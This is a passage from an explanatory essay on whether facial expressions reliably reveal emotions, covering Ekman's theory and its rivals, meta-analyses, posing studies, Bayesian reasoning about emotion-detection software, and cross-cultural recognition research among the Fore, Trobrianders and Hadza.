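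Ekman and Friesen's 1978 entries include several versions of each emotion. For anger, Snoek and colleagues list six, ranging from AU4+5+7+10+22+23 with an open mouth to AU4 with either AU5 or AU7. Another is AU17+24, a raised chin and pressed lips with no brow or eyelid movement, which is hard to reconcile with Ekman's 1992 statement that every anger expression has lowered brows and raised upper lids. AU12 alone can represent happiness, and AU20 alone fear.

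A developer therefore has to choose how many action units to require for an emotion. Suppose a detector finds AU4 and AU7 on a man who is squinting at small print. A rule that requires only 4+7 would label him angry, but one that requires 4+5+7+23 would not. Shorter configurations correctly identify more angry people, which improves reliability, but they also mislabel more people who aren't angry, which lowers specificity.

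A rule for one emotion can also match the face assigned to another. All four units of the surprise configuration (1+2+5+26) are also in the fear configuration, and the overlap between the two is 0.73, higher than the overlap between the two proposals for anger. A simple rule that labels a face as surprise whenever those four units are present will give that label to every textbook fear face.

### Rival theories

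Few researchers in this debate deny that emotions have some universal features. Irish cites a survey by Ekman in which 88% of emotion researchers agreed that there is compelling evidence for universals "in any aspect of emotion". They disagree about whether individual emotions have their own facial expressions and, if not, what facial movements convey. Suppose that this time the man with the cancelled flight lowers his brows and tightens his lips. On Ekman's theory, he is angry and his expression is part of the anger.

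In Alan Fridlund's behavioural ecology view, facial expressions signal what a person is likely to do next or wants someone else to do. The man's scowl warns the clerk that he won't go away quietly, and he could produce it whether or not he felt angry. The scowl should therefore depend on who is watching and what he wants from them. If he read about the cancellation alone at home, he should scowl less, even if he felt just as angry. People do make faces when alone, but Fridlund argues that they are imagining an audience. Ekman objects that an expression can be both a signal and an expression of emotion, and he and Friesen had already written that company can strengthen or weaken an expression. The imagined audience also raises the same difficulty as display rules, because a researcher can always suppose one after the fact.

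Appraisal theorists start from how people evaluate a situation: whether it is new, whether it is pleasant, whether it blocks a goal, and whether they can do anything about it. In Klaus Scherer's version, separate evaluations produce separate facial movements. The man's brows might lower because something is in his way, and his lips might tighten because he thinks he can fight the decision. Scherer also expects the movements to appear one after another as the person makes each evaluation. Software based on this theory would still use action units but would not need emotion labels, because AU4 would already mean something like "obstacle".

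Not every appraisal theorist goes this far, and some versions of the theory are compatible with a fixed set of basic emotions. Ekman argues against the idea that an expression's meaning comes from its individual movements. He knows of no good evidence for it, and he argues that even if single movements did have universal meanings, they might have acquired them from the whole expressions in which they occur. He adds that some disgust faces consist of only one movement, so their meaning can't come from combining the meanings of several.

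James Russell's account is closer to what Ekman believed before his cross-cultural work. Russell describes feelings along two dimensions, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (sleepy to highly activated). Observers can see from the man's face that he feels bad and is worked up. They call it anger because they know about the flight, or because a researcher's list of words includes "anger". If Russell is right, people should agree more about valence and arousal than about the specific emotion, and often confuse emotions that are close on both dimensions, such as anger and fear.

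Lisa Feldman Barrett goes further in her theory of constructed emotion. Van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger (2025), in *Basic emotions or constructed emotions*, summarise it as a general theory of how the brain regulates the body, in which emotion categories don't exist independently of the people who perceive them. The man's brain uses a learned concept of anger to make sense of his bodily state and his situation. Another angry passenger might cry, laugh or sit still, and the same scowl might appear on someone doing a crossword. Fugate and Franco similarly say that observers learn to connect a scowl with anger when others label it or when the situation makes the meaning clear. On this view, even a carefully revised table of configurations won't work well across situations.

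van Heijst and colleagues think that the two camps are partly talking past each other, with basic emotion theorists explaining emotion as an evolved reaction and Barrett explaining the conscious feeling. That may help with the argument about evolution. It helps less with faces, because Ekman expects an emotion to have a characteristic face and Barrett doesn't.

Proponents of basic emotion theory have also revised it. Keltner and Alan Cowen keep the idea that emotions have recognisable expressions, but they distinguish more than twenty categories and include the voice, head and posture as well as the face. They treat the links between expressions and emotions as probabilistic, so a scowl makes anger more likely but doesn't establish it. They also allow categories to overlap gradually, whereas Ekman explicitly declined to propose fuzzy boundaries between his emotion families. The revised theory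 is more plausible than the original but predicts less about any single face. It doesn't specify whether the links are strong enough to support a label or too weak to be useful in practice.

Many observations, such as a man scowling when an airline cancels his flight, fit all six accounts. The findings below would be harder to reconcile with each of them.

| Theory | What would count against it |
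|---|---|
| Ekman's basic emotions | People who feel an emotion strongly, with no reason to hide it, seldom make any of its predicted faces, or make them just as often when they feel something else |
| Keltner and Cowen's revision | Knowing which emotion someone feels barely helps to predict their expression, even with many categories and with the voice and posture included |
| Fridlund's behavioural ecology | Faces follow feelings closely and stay the same whoever is watching and whatever the person wants from them |
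| Scherer's appraisal theory | Single units don't change with the evaluations assigned to them; for example, brows lower no more often when people meet an obstacle |
| Russell's dimensions | Without context or a list of words, observers reliably tell apart the faces of emotions with similar valence and arousal |
| Barrett's constructed emotion | One configuration appears reliably and specifically with one emotion across many situations, including among people who have no concept of that emotion |

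## Do people make the predicted faces when they feel the emotion?

According to Ekman's theory, people who feel an emotion strongly and have no reason to hide it should usually make one of its predicted faces. To check this for anger, a researcher needs angry people, some evidence of their anger besides their faces, and a record of the action units they used. Getting all three at once is hard. Some researchers provoke an emotion in the laboratory, some watch people at events that ought to be emotional, and others ask people to pose the face they would make in a particular situation.

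In a typical laboratory study, a psychologist shows a volunteer an upsetting film, records her face and asks what she felt. Rosenberg and Ekman did this in 1994, comparing viewers' moment-by-moment reports of their feelings with their faces at the same points in the film. This gives the most direct evidence of feeling of any method here. But researchers can't ethically terrify or enrage a volunteer, so the feelings are often mild, and people aren't always good at reporting them.

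People feel stronger emotions at real events such as Olympic finals, but it is hard to know which ones. A judo player who has just lost a final may be sad, angry, ashamed or relieved that it is over, and researchers usually have to guess from the result.

Posing is easy to do and covers any emotion, but a posed face shows what someone believes the expression looks like, or wants to convey. The instructions also matter. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021) complain that most posing studies give untrained people a single bare scenario, such as "You have been insulted, and you are very angry about it". They think this pushes people toward a stereotype.

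### When people report the emotion

*Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) reports three meta-analyses of studies that measured both emotion and facial expression for happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise. Each meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate.

| What they counted | Average |
|---|---|
| The full predicted configuration, coded with FACS, appeared with the emotion | 0.13 |
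| The full or a partial configuration, coded with FACS or another system, appeared with the emotion | 0.23 |
| Correlation between the intensity of the reported emotion and the intensity of the predicted expression | 0.30 |

People who felt one of the six emotions made the complete predicted face about one time in eight, and a complete or partial version less than one time in four. These estimates of reliability are low. They were highest for disgust and lowest for surprise. Results also varied considerably between groups of participants, so the predicted faces may be much more common in some conditions than the averages suggest.

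Defenders of basic emotion theory often reply that a person may show only part of an expression, such as lowered brows without tightened lips. The second figure already includes these partial expressions. Counting them also lowers specificity, which neither figure measures.

Another reply is that the emotions in these studies were too weak. Ekman had suggested that a feeling may need to reach a certain strength before it shows, so a mildly irritating task might irritate people without changing their expressions. The modest correlation with intensity doesn't rule this out, since the correlation would be low if nearly everyone in the sample felt the emotion only weakly. Surprise, which had the lowest figures of the six emotions, is harder to explain this way because researchers can strongly surprise people without harming them.

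Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. They estimate that the association is up to 50% stronger than a typical finding in social psychology, and stronger than about three quarters of the effects that earlier meta-analyses in social and personality psychology had reported.

The two sides use "reliably" differently. Witkower and colleagues mean that the association is real and, by their field's standards, large, which seems right. Durán and Fernández-Dols mean that the face usually comes with the emotion, which it doesn't. The second sense matters more for software that labels one person at a time, and a correlation of 0.30 is not much help there. If the strength of feelings and the strength of expressions both follow a bell curve, someone who feels more disgust than average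 will show more of the predicted face than average about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no relationship.

### Athletes, sighted and blind

Laboratory volunteers may have too little at stake to make the predicted faces. David Matsumoto and Bob Willingham (2009) used FACS to code the faces of judo athletes at the 2004 Olympic and Paralympic Games. Winners' and losers' faces differed. Athletes made much the same facial movements, both in individual action units and in whole configurations, whether they were sighted, had been born blind or had lost their sight later.

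This is good evidence that people can learn an expression without seeing it, which counts against any theory that children learn expressions entirely by copying. It is weaker evidence about reliability, because the researchers inferred the athletes' feelings from their match results. It is fair to assume that someone who has just won an Olympic medal is happy, but much less clear what a silver medallist feels.

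According to Psyciencia, a Spanish-language psychology site, José-Miguel Fernández-Dols's group in Madrid observed dozens of Olympic athletes, as well as football fans and bullfighters, during strong emotion. The group concluded instead that expressions such as the smile are tools for dealing with other people more than signs of a basic emotion, which is close to Fridlund's theory.

Observations of athletes can't easily settle the disagreement between Fridlund and Ekman. If an athlete smiles only when turning to the crowd, Fridlund can say that the smile was a signal to the spectators, and Ekman can say that a display rule suppressed it until then. Display rules are a less convincing explanation when few people make the predicted faces in the laboratory, where a volunteer may be watching a film alone. They could still play a part, since the volunteer usually knows about the camera.

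### When people pose the emotion

Sato, Hyniewska and colleagues (2019), in *Facial Expressions of Basic Emotions in Japanese Laypeople*, gave 65 Japanese volunteers one scenario for each of the six emotions. In the fear scenario, the lights went out while they were at home alone. In the surprise scenario, a kitten jumped out of a box that should have been empty. Each time, the researchers named the emotion and asked the volunteers to make the face they normally would. The volunteers could rehearse for as long as they liked while watching themselves on a monitor. Afterwards they copied photographs of the textbook expressions.

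FaceReader, the facial coding program sold by Noldus, then scored each face from 0 to 1 for the six emotions and for neutral. Its network was trained on prototypical expressions, so a high anger score means that a face closely resembles the textbook angry face. The scores are therefore a poor measure of whether someone is angry, but they suit this experiment, which measured how closely people's own expressions match the textbook ones.

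The target emotion scored clearly higher than any other for all six emotions when the volunteers copied the photographs, but only for happiness and surprise when they worked from the scenarios.

| Emotion in the scenario | How the target emotion scored |
|---|---|
| Happiness, surprise | Higher than every other score |
| Anger, sadness | Higher than the other five emotions, but not reliably higher than neutral |
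| Disgust | Higher than fear, happiness and surprise, but not anger, sadness or neutral |
| Fear | Higher than happiness only |

The copying task makes these results more convincing because it shows that the volunteers could move the necessary muscles and that the software could recognise the resulting textbook faces. So the weak scores for fear and disgust probably mean that people chose to do something else with their faces.

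Display rules might account for some of this. Sato and colleagues asked for the faces people would "normally display", so volunteers may have shown as much restraint as they would in company. They also mention an earlier finding that Eastern participants moved their faces less than Western ones. Restraint would fit the angry and sad faces, which looked partly neutral, but it fits the fearful faces less well because the scenario put the volunteer alone in the dark.

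Western results are similar. Sato and colleagues describe three earlier studies that used scenarios for the same six emotions and FACS coding:

- Six drama students in Canada often used AU6 and AU12 for happiness, but they rarely wrinkled their noses (AU9) for disgust, and they often added units that the theory didn't predict.
- In Italy, 14 sighted and 14 blind people used the predicted units more than other units for emotions such as anger, happiness and surprise, but not for fear or sadness. The pattern was the same in both groups.
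- Twelve professional actors in Germany gave no strong evidence of the many emotion-specific configurations that the theory predicts.

All of these samples are small, and the scenarios were fairly simple. Le Mau and colleagues had better material. They used 604 photographs from two books by Howard Schatz, in which professional actors respond to detailed situations. In one, a biker comes out of a bar just as someone in a Porsche backs into his Harley. Three experts coded the photographs with FACS by hand, because the team's certified coders had found that software systematically got certain units wrong. That finding is also a reason for some caution about the Japanese results for individual units.

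Le Mau and colleagues had 839 people read the descriptions of the situations, without the pictures, and rate them for thirteen emotions. They assigned each situation to the emotion with the highest median rating, then compared the actor's face with the predicted configuration for that emotion. They scored the match with the same formula used to measure agreement between FACS coders.

They counted reliability of 70% or more as strong, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak. None of the thirteen emotions had strong reliability. Only fear, happiness and surprise had both moderate reliability and moderate specificity. Anger did not, although it had the most situations (128). Awe, shame and contempt had only two, nine and eleven situations, so their results mean very little.

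Le Mau and colleagues tested whether the thirteen ready-made categories were the wrong ones. They had an algorithm group situations with similar ratings across all thirteen emotions, and chose the number of groups that made the faces within each group most alike, which was 80. In 34 of these groups, the typical match between two faces was at least 0.4. Only one of the 34 had faces that resembled a single predicted configuration, the one for fear. The faces in another looked like a blend of fear and surprise. In a third, the actors consistently used AU6, AU7 and AU12, as the theory predicts for happiness and amusement, but readers had associated the situations with happiness, interest, pride and surprise.

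Faces were more consistent within many of the 34 groups than within the thirteen emotions, which Le Mau and colleagues take as support for the idea that expressions fit situations. The support may be weaker than they suggest, because ten of the twelve most consistent groups contained only two to four pictures. A few faces can easily look alike by chance, particularly when the researchers have chosen the grouping that makes faces look most alike.

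A simpler objection is that nobody asked the actors what they were playing. Readers may have expected the biker to be furious while the actor played disbelief. A mismatch like that would lower the reliability figures even if angry people always scowled. On the other hand, actors are paid to make feelings legible, so their faces might match the predicted expressions more closely than most people's.

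The posing studies and the meta-analysis disagree about surprise and disgust. Surprise is among the clearest emotions when people pose, but it had the lowest figures when people reported feeling it. Disgust had the highest figures when people felt it, yet the Japanese volunteers' posed disgust was hard to tell from anger, and the Canadian students rarely wrinkled their noses. Differences between the studies may explain part of this, but the obvious reading is that people share a clear idea of what a surprised face looks like and seldom make that face when surprised, so a program trained on posed faces would learn the shared idea.

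### From a scowl to anger

Hardly anyone in this dispute believes that faces and feelings are unrelated, or that they match perfectly. *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, an online essay, points out that the real correlations between situations and faces lie between those extremes. The dispute is about whether the link is strong enough to infer the feeling from the face.

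The Association for Psychological Science commissioned the review by Barrett and colleagues to answer this question. According to the association's *Members in the Media*, the five reviewers came from different theoretical camps and spent two years examining more than 1,000 studies. Barrett says they weren't sure they could agree, but they did. They required an expression to be both reliable and specific. Le Mau and colleagues took their 70% standard for strong reliability from this review. Basic emotion researchers had originally proposed the review's cut-offs for studies of how people label faces, so the reviewers didn't invent an unusually hard test.

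The evidence on expression fell well below the standard. In Northeastern Global News' *'Emotion detection' AI is a $20 billion industry*, Barrett says people make the expected expression "about 20 to 30 percent of the time". *Від усмішки Мони Лізи до судових вироків* (2026), on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports a more recent figure for anger from a 2026 paper by Barrett and colleagues in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. In Western studies, angry people scowl 35% of the time.

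These figures are easy to turn around by mistake. *What's Not Written on Your Face*, a newsletter article about the 2019 review, told its readers that a scowl indicates anger only 30% of the time. But 30% is roughly how often angry people scowl. How often scowling people are angry is a different number, and it depends on two more quantities: how often people scowl when they aren't angry (the false alarm rate), and how common anger is in the first place (the base rate). Bayes' rule combines the three:

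chance of anger given a scowl = (reliability × base rate) ÷ (reliability × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose people are angry in 10% of the moments a camera sees them, and scowl in 10% of the other moments because they are concentrating, squinting or confused. These two figures are made up for illustration, but the reliability of 0.35, the share of angry moments with a scowl, comes from research. In 1,000 moments, people would then be angry in 100 and scowl in 35 of those. They would also scowl in 90 of the 900 other moments. Anger would therefore account for 35 of the 125 scowls, so the chance of anger given a scowl would be 0.28.

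The result is close to the newsletter's 30%, but only by coincidence. Changing one input at a time moves it a long way:

| Reliability | False alarm rate | Base rate | Chance of anger given a scowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.66 |
| 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.78 |

Even if reliability doubled to the "strong" level of 0.70, most scowls would still come from people who aren't angry. Cutting the false alarm rate to 2% would help more, even though most angry people would still go unnoticed. Specificity can therefore matter more than reliability when inferring feelings from faces, and studies that only count how often angry people scowl don't measure specificity.

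The last two rows use the same faces and differ only in where the camera is. A scowl is very weak evidence of anger in a quiet office where people are seldom angry, but fairly good evidence at a complaints desk where half the customers are. Much of such a system's accuracy could therefore come from information about the setting.

The first row also shows how both sides can claim support from the same data. A scowl is useful evidence of anger, since it raises the chance from 10% to 28%, but nearly three out of four scowls occur without anger. The absence of a scowl is very weak evidence against anger, since it lowers the chance only from 10% to about 7%.

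People also make this inference in court. Melissa Lucio was sentenced to death in Texas in 2008 after a Texas Ranger testified at her trial that her bowed head and averted eyes showed guilt. To judge that testimony, a jury would need to know how often innocent people in her position look down, and many probably do. According to InternetUA, Barrett and colleagues concluded that nobody can determine feelings or guilt from a face, and this conclusion helped halt her execution in 2022. In 2026, an appeals court refused to overturn the verdict.

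### More categories and millions of videos

Some defenders accept the low figures but attribute them to overly broad emotion categories. If "happiness" covers amusement, relief, pride and love, and each has its own expression, no single configuration will appear often. Cowen and Keltner (2021), in *Semantic Space Theory*, propose deriving the categories from data. Researchers would gather a wide range of expressions, find how many distinct kinds occur systematically, identify the concepts that describe them best, and check whether the kinds have sharp boundaries or blend gradually.

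That takes far more faces than anyone could code by hand. Alan Cowen argues in *Semantic Spaces, Big Data, and AI in Emotion Science*, published in Emotion Researcher, that the future of emotion science depends on big data and artificial intelligence. He describes a search for expressions that led from improv clubs and museums to the offices of large technology companies.

The largest study in this programme was published in *Nature* in 2021 by Cowen, Keltner and colleagues. They trained a neural network on faces that human raters had labelled, then used it to score sixteen kinds of expression in six million videos from 144 countries. Other software identified what each video was about, such as a wedding or a sporting event. Each kind of expression was more common in some contexts than in others, and about 70% of this pattern was the same across twelve regions of the world.

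This is impressive evidence that expressions aren't random or purely local, and it answers the complaints about artificial laboratories and too few categories. It doesn't measure reliability, though, because nobody knows what the people in the videos felt. A network that finds more smiles at weddings has linked an expression to an occasion, and guests also smile at weddings because they're expected to. The expression categories came from raters, so they reflect what observers see in a face. An expression can also be several times more common at weddings than elsewhere even if most guests aren't making it most of the time.

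Barrett and colleagues go further in their 2026 paper, which reviews machine learning studies from both sides of the debate over what the categories of emotion are and whether each has its own face. Scientists had hoped that AI would settle this debate, according to Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026). But Barrett and colleagues argue that the models only reproduced the assumptions and examples that their builders had put in. A team that believes in fixed categories collects examples of each, gives each face one label and trains a network to tell the labels apart. The network's success is not evidence that the categories exist outside the labels, since a network could also learn to sort faces into made-up categories.

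The argument is strong against studies that treat a classifier's accuracy as proof that its categories are valid. It seems to me weaker against the video study, because the labels alone can't make an expression more common at weddings in twelve regions of the world. The criticism would apply there only if the builders' assumptions had also created the link between expression and context, for example if raters had labelled faces partly by guessing the occasion from the background.

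Barrett and colleagues propose testing the rival theories by analysing the same varied data under each one, including voice, words and context as well as the face. For anger, one team might look for a single pattern shared by everyone, while another lets the pattern differ between people and situations. Both could then try to predict the feelings of new people in new situations. If angry faces share a core pattern, the second team should find it even though it didn't assume there was one.

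Barrett's group has tried something similar with brain scans. An earlier study had reported that each of 34 emotion categories went with its own pattern of brain activity. Westlin, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience*, reanalysed its data with fewer assumptions about how the activity would vary. They did not recover the original patterns and found large differences between individuals. They conclude that a hypothesis should hold up under several methods of analysis before anyone takes it seriously. That is sensible, but a method that assumes less can also miss a weak pattern, so failing to recover the patterns doesn't show that they were absent.

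Azari, Westlin and colleagues (2020) had earlier raised the same worry in *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain*, where they compared classifiers trained on emotion labels with algorithms that group the data without labels. *Naturalistic multimodal emotion data with deep learning can advance the theoretical understanding of emotion*, a 2025 review, argues that deep learning could instead help unite a field that still disagrees about what emotions are, provided that the data come from natural settings and cover more than the face. Barrett and colleagues are more doubtful about machine learning, but they want much the same kind of data.

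Shared data might not end the argument. Barrett and Theriault (2025) suggest in *What's Real?* that evidence has failed to resolve it partly because the two traditions disagree about what an emotion category is. Researchers in one tradition expect instances of anger to resemble each other closely, and may blame a failed replication on sloppy work. Researchers in the other expect instances of anger to vary, and try to explain the same variation. This may be true of the theorists, but a common test could still settle a narrower question. Both sides could agree beforehand on how accurately a face should predict what the person reports feeling, then measure whether it does.

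## Do people in different cultures read the same emotion in a face?

Most research on universal expressions has measured perceived emotion by asking people what a photographed face means, which is easier than making people angry in a laboratory. An actor poses a face, and a researcher shows the photograph to people in several countries with a short list of emotion words in their own language. If most people in every country pick "anger", the researcher concludes that people everywhere recognise anger in that face. People who can't read hear a word or a brief story instead, and point to one of several photographs.

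### The early studies

Ekman (1993) recalls that Tomkins advised both him and Izard on studies of this kind without telling either about the other. Ekman thinks this secrecy helped the science by producing independent replications. But according to the Paul Ekman Group, both men used photographs from Tomkins's collection. Ekman kept the photographs that showed muscle movements he had specified beforehand, while Izard kept the ones that American students agreed about. Izard's method almost guarantees high agreement among Americans, but not among people from other cultures.

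Ekman later pooled results from 21 literate countries, including Izard's results. In every country, most people chose the predicted word for the happy, sad and disgusted faces. Most people also chose the predicted word for surprise in 20 countries, for fear in 19 and for anger in 18. In the remaining six cases, the predicted word was still the most common answer.

People in those countries could have learned the expressions from films and magazines. So in 1967 Ekman went to Papua New Guinea to study the South Fore, most of whom had met few or no outsiders. He writes that they had never seen a photograph or a film. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* (Gendron, Hoemann and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fore as less isolated and in sustained contact with settlers and missionaries.

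The first results, which Ekman, Richard Sorenson and Friesen published in 1969, were mixed. Penn State's *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory*, a textbook chapter, reprints the percentages of people who chose the predicted word:

| Face | United States | Japan | Fore, answering in Pidgin | Fore, answering in Fore | Sadong, Borneo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 97 | 87 | 99 | 82 | 92 |
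| Anger | 69 | 63 | 56 | 50 | 64 |
| Sadness | 73 | 74 | 55 | 56 chose anger | 52 |
| Fear | 88 | 71 | 46 | 54 | 40 |
| Surprise | 91 | 87 | 38 | 45 | 36 |
| Disgust or contempt | 82 | 82 | 29 | 44 | 26 chose sadness |

Agreement on the happy face was high everywhere. But most of the Fore who answered in their own language called the sad face angry. This looks a lot like what Ekman says would be evidence against universality, which is a majority in one culture seeing anger where a majority in another sees fear. He says no such disagreement occurred in the 21 literate countries.

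The task may partly explain this result, since people who can't read have to remember the whole list of words. For their 1971 study, Ekman and Friesen switched to stories. They first asked some Fore to make up a story for each photograph, to find out what events they connected with it. A translator then read out stories based on those events, and participants pointed to the face that fitted. Vaninetti (2023), in *Ekman & Friesen (1971) Critique*, gives the sample as 189 adults, who chose among three photographs, and 130 children, who chose between two. In the fear story, someone is alone in a house without a knife, axe or bow, and a wild pig stands in the doorway. Four of the six stories also named the emotion, so participants were still partly matching a word to a face.

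The adults picked the predicted face 86% to 100% of the time for happiness, 82% to 87% for anger, 77% to 89% for disgust, 69% to 87% for sadness, and 65% to 71% for surprise. For fear, the result depended on which other photographs they could choose:

| Other two photographs shown with the fear face | Adults who chose the fear face |
|---|---|
| Sadness, disgust | 87% |
| Anger, disgust | 64% |
| Surprise, disgust | 52% |
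| Surprise, happiness | 48% |
| Surprise, sadness | 28% |

In the last of these sets, 67% chose the surprise face for the story about the pig. Ekman describes this as a failure to tell fear and surprise apart, but the confusion mostly went one way, since 71% chose the surprise face over fear and disgust when the story was about surprise. The surprise face seems to have suited both stories.

Penn State takes the children's high scores as support for an evolved ability. However, a child who guesses between two photographs is right half the time, and an adult who guesses among three is right a third of the time. The usual correction for guessing is

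corrected score = (share correct − 1/n) ÷ (1 − 1/n),

where n is the number of photographs. For the sadness story, 85% of children chose the sad face over an angry one, and 81% of adults chose it over an angry and a fearful one. After correction the scores are 0.70 and 0.72, so the children's advantage disappears.

### How a short list can produce agreement

In a 1994 critique of these studies, James Russell objected that participants had to choose an emotion from the researcher's list, that the faces were posed and preselected, and that each participant usually judged all the faces in turn, so they could compare faces and rule out answers. Many participants were college students, whose textbooks may have taught them the theory.

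The fixed list of emotion words is probably the biggest problem. Suppose that 100 people see a scowling man and may describe him with any word they like (the numbers are invented). Thirty say "frustrated", 25 "angry", 20 "concentrating", 15 "annoyed" and 10 "suspicious". Now the researcher gives them only six words to choose from: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. The people who said "frustrated", "angry" or "annoyed" all choose "anger", which makes 70. The other 30 have no good option. If half of them settle for "anger" and the rest choose other words, the study reports 85% agreement on "anger", even though only 25 people said "angry" when they could use any word.

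Russell got a similar effect with a standard photograph of anger. By changing the list of possible answers, he got majorities to call it contempt, disgust or frustration. When the list included both "anger" and "frustration", only about one person in eight chose "anger". Many of the labels used to train software have the same problem. The *EmoGenie* annotators, for example, had six emotions and "neutral" to choose from.

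People can also beat chance without recognising any particular emotion. Crivelli, Jarillo and colleagues, in *Reading Emotions From Faces in Two Indigenous Societies*, give the example of someone who can tell only that a face looks unpleasant and highly activated. Given six emotions to choose from, she can rule out happiness, sadness and surprise, and a guess among the other three will be right a third of the time. A researcher who sets chance at one in six would count that as recognition.

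### Ekman's and Izard's replies

Ekman first replies that if "anger" and "fear" had no more to do with these faces than nonsense syllables such as "oto" and "nim", people would have disagreed about which word to choose, but they didn't. This rules out no connection between the words and the faces, but still allows a loose one, which is all the invented example requires. Gendron and colleagues also cite experiments in which having people choose from a set made invented emotion categories and made-up vocal sounds look universal, so even Ekman's point about nonsense syllables may be weaker than it seems.

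His second reply is better. In 1971 Izard had already let people in Britain, France, Greece and the United States use their own words, and most emotions still came out the same. Jerry Boucher and Gary Carlson did likewise in the United States and Malaysia, including among the Temuan, an aboriginal group. Neither team said much about how they had sorted the free answers into categories, which is a real gap, because counting "frustrated" as anger would bring back part of the problem. Ekman also points to one of Russell's own studies, in which Canadians, Greeks and Japanese labelled six faces freely. In 17 of the 18 combinations of group and face, the most common answer was the predicted one. (The most common answer need not be a majority.)

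The exception was that the Japanese called the fear face "surprise". Penn State's *Fear Facial Expressions* describes a 1989 study by Matsumoto and Ekman that found the same result, even though participants chose from a list. Of the Japanese answers for the fear photographs, 31% were "fear" and 50% were "surprise", and the researchers dropped fear from the rest of the study. The Fore had also favoured the surprise face. Since the textbook fear face contains every unit of the surprise face, the confusion may come as much from the photographs as from culture.

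Researchers also disagreed about whether the experimenters had influenced the Fore. Sorenson, who had filmed the first expedition, later reported that conversations between translators and participants may have steered the answers. Ekman replies that Sorenson was there only in the first year, before the team introduced precautions. He also cites the anthropologist Karl Heider and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who expected to prove him wrong but got nearly the same results when they repeated the story task with the Dani, a still more isolated people in West Irian. This is strong evidence against experimenter bias, though it doesn't address the limits of the task itself. The 1969 figures also remain puzzling. Gendron and colleagues note that Sorenson published nearly identical numbers for some of the Fore, but described them as free answers rather than choices from a list.

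The anthropologist Margaret Mead objected that posed faces might be universal even if spontaneous ones weren't. Ekman thought it illogical to suppose that people could read posed faces they had never seen in real life. He and his colleagues also secretly filmed Japanese and American students watching stressful and neutral films. Observers from both countries then guessed which kind of film each student was watching, and they made virtually the same judgments whichever country the student came from. This result extends the evidence to spontaneous faces, but only for distinguishing stress from calm. As Ekman acknowledges, the observers could have agreed even if every Japanese student had shown disgust and every American sadness.

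### Sorting faces and pointing to them

Later researchers tried to give participants fewer hints. Gendron and another group of colleagues (2014) asked Himba people in Namibia to sort photographs of faces into piles. When the Himba sorted freely, their piles differed from those of a Western comparison group. The piles became more similar after the researchers introduced the emotion concepts, which suggests that the words in the usual task produce some of the agreement between cultures. But the Himba often described the faces as "laughing" or "looking", and someone who sorts by action may still be able to see an emotion.

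Crivelli, Jarillo and colleagues kept the pointing task but removed some of its clues. They tested 68 children and adolescents in the Trobriand Islands, off Papua New Guinea, and 113 children in Madrid. Each participant heard only one emotion word, so nobody could answer by elimination, and the six photographs included a neutral face. Two of the researchers had learned the local language and ran the study in it.

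The Spanish children chose the predicted face 93% of the time and the Trobrianders 32%. The Trobriand figures were 58% for happiness, 46% for sadness, 31% for fear, 25% for disgust and 7% for anger; guessing would give 17%. The Trobrianders' answers still mostly separated pleasant from unpleasant faces and, to a lesser extent, calm from activated ones, as predicted by the theory of Russell, who was one of the researchers. A second study on Matemo Island in Mozambique gave somewhat higher figures overall, with 56% for happiness and between 22% and 53% for the other emotions.

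The 7% for anger comes from only 15 children, who saw two sets of photographs each, but it fits with the results of *The fear gasping face as a threat display in a Melanesian society* (Crivelli, Russell and colleagues, 2016). In that study, 36 young Trobrianders matched faces to emotions, and 56% picked the gasping "fear" face for anger, while only 6% picked the scowl. To check this, the researchers asked 58 other Trobriand adolescents which of four people was about to attack. The gasping face got 78% of the choices and the scowl 16%. Among 58 Spanish adolescents, the scowl was the most common choice, at 47%.

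This is probably the most striking result in the later research, because the Trobrianders agreed with one another on an answer the theory doesn't predict. Still, in the emotion task, 39% also chose the face for fear, more than chose any other face.

Kret and Straffon (2018), in *Reply to Crivelli et al*, think the photographs explain much of the result. A gasping mouth is open and relaxed, with the teeth mostly hidden. In the photographs the Trobrianders saw, the lip corners were pulled back and the teeth showed, which is closer to the bared-teeth face of other primates. Bared teeth commonly signal threat in Melanesian art and on the gargoyles of medieval churches. If Kret and Straffon are right, the Trobriand reading is less specific to the islands than it seems. They add that widely used photograph collections label both mouths "fear". A developer who trains software on such a collection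 therefore gives one label to two different sets of movements.

Suttie (2017) reports another doubt, from the psychologist Disa Sauter, about how consistent the Trobriand findings are. In one study, 56% of young Trobrianders chose the gasping face for anger, compared with 30% in the other. Samples this small can easily produce such a difference, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

### The Hadza in their own words

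Gendron, Hoemann and colleagues studied the Hadza of Tanzania, who still hunted and gathered much of their food at the time. They showed six posed faces to 43 Hadza adults and 45 Americans and asked what each person shown was feeling, without giving a list of answers to choose from.

| Face | Predicted word | Hadza | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scowl | Anger | 65% | 69% |
| Smile | Happiness | 44% | 78% |
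| Wide eyes | Surprise | 15% | 76% |
| Pout | Sadness | 12% | 76% |
| Wide-eyed gasp | Fear | 7% | 67% |
| Wrinkled nose | Disgust | 0% | 69% |

Only the scowl and the smile exceeded chance among the Hadza. The researchers set chance at 16%, which is a strange baseline for a task without a list of words, because someone free to use any word is unlikely to say "disgust" one time in six by luck. But the figures for the other four faces are low whatever the baseline.

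The Hadza nearly matched the Americans on the scowl, which they usually labeled with their word for anger. But they also used that word for many other faces, including 11 times for the pout and 9 times for the gasp. Fewer than half of its about 61 uses were for the scowl.

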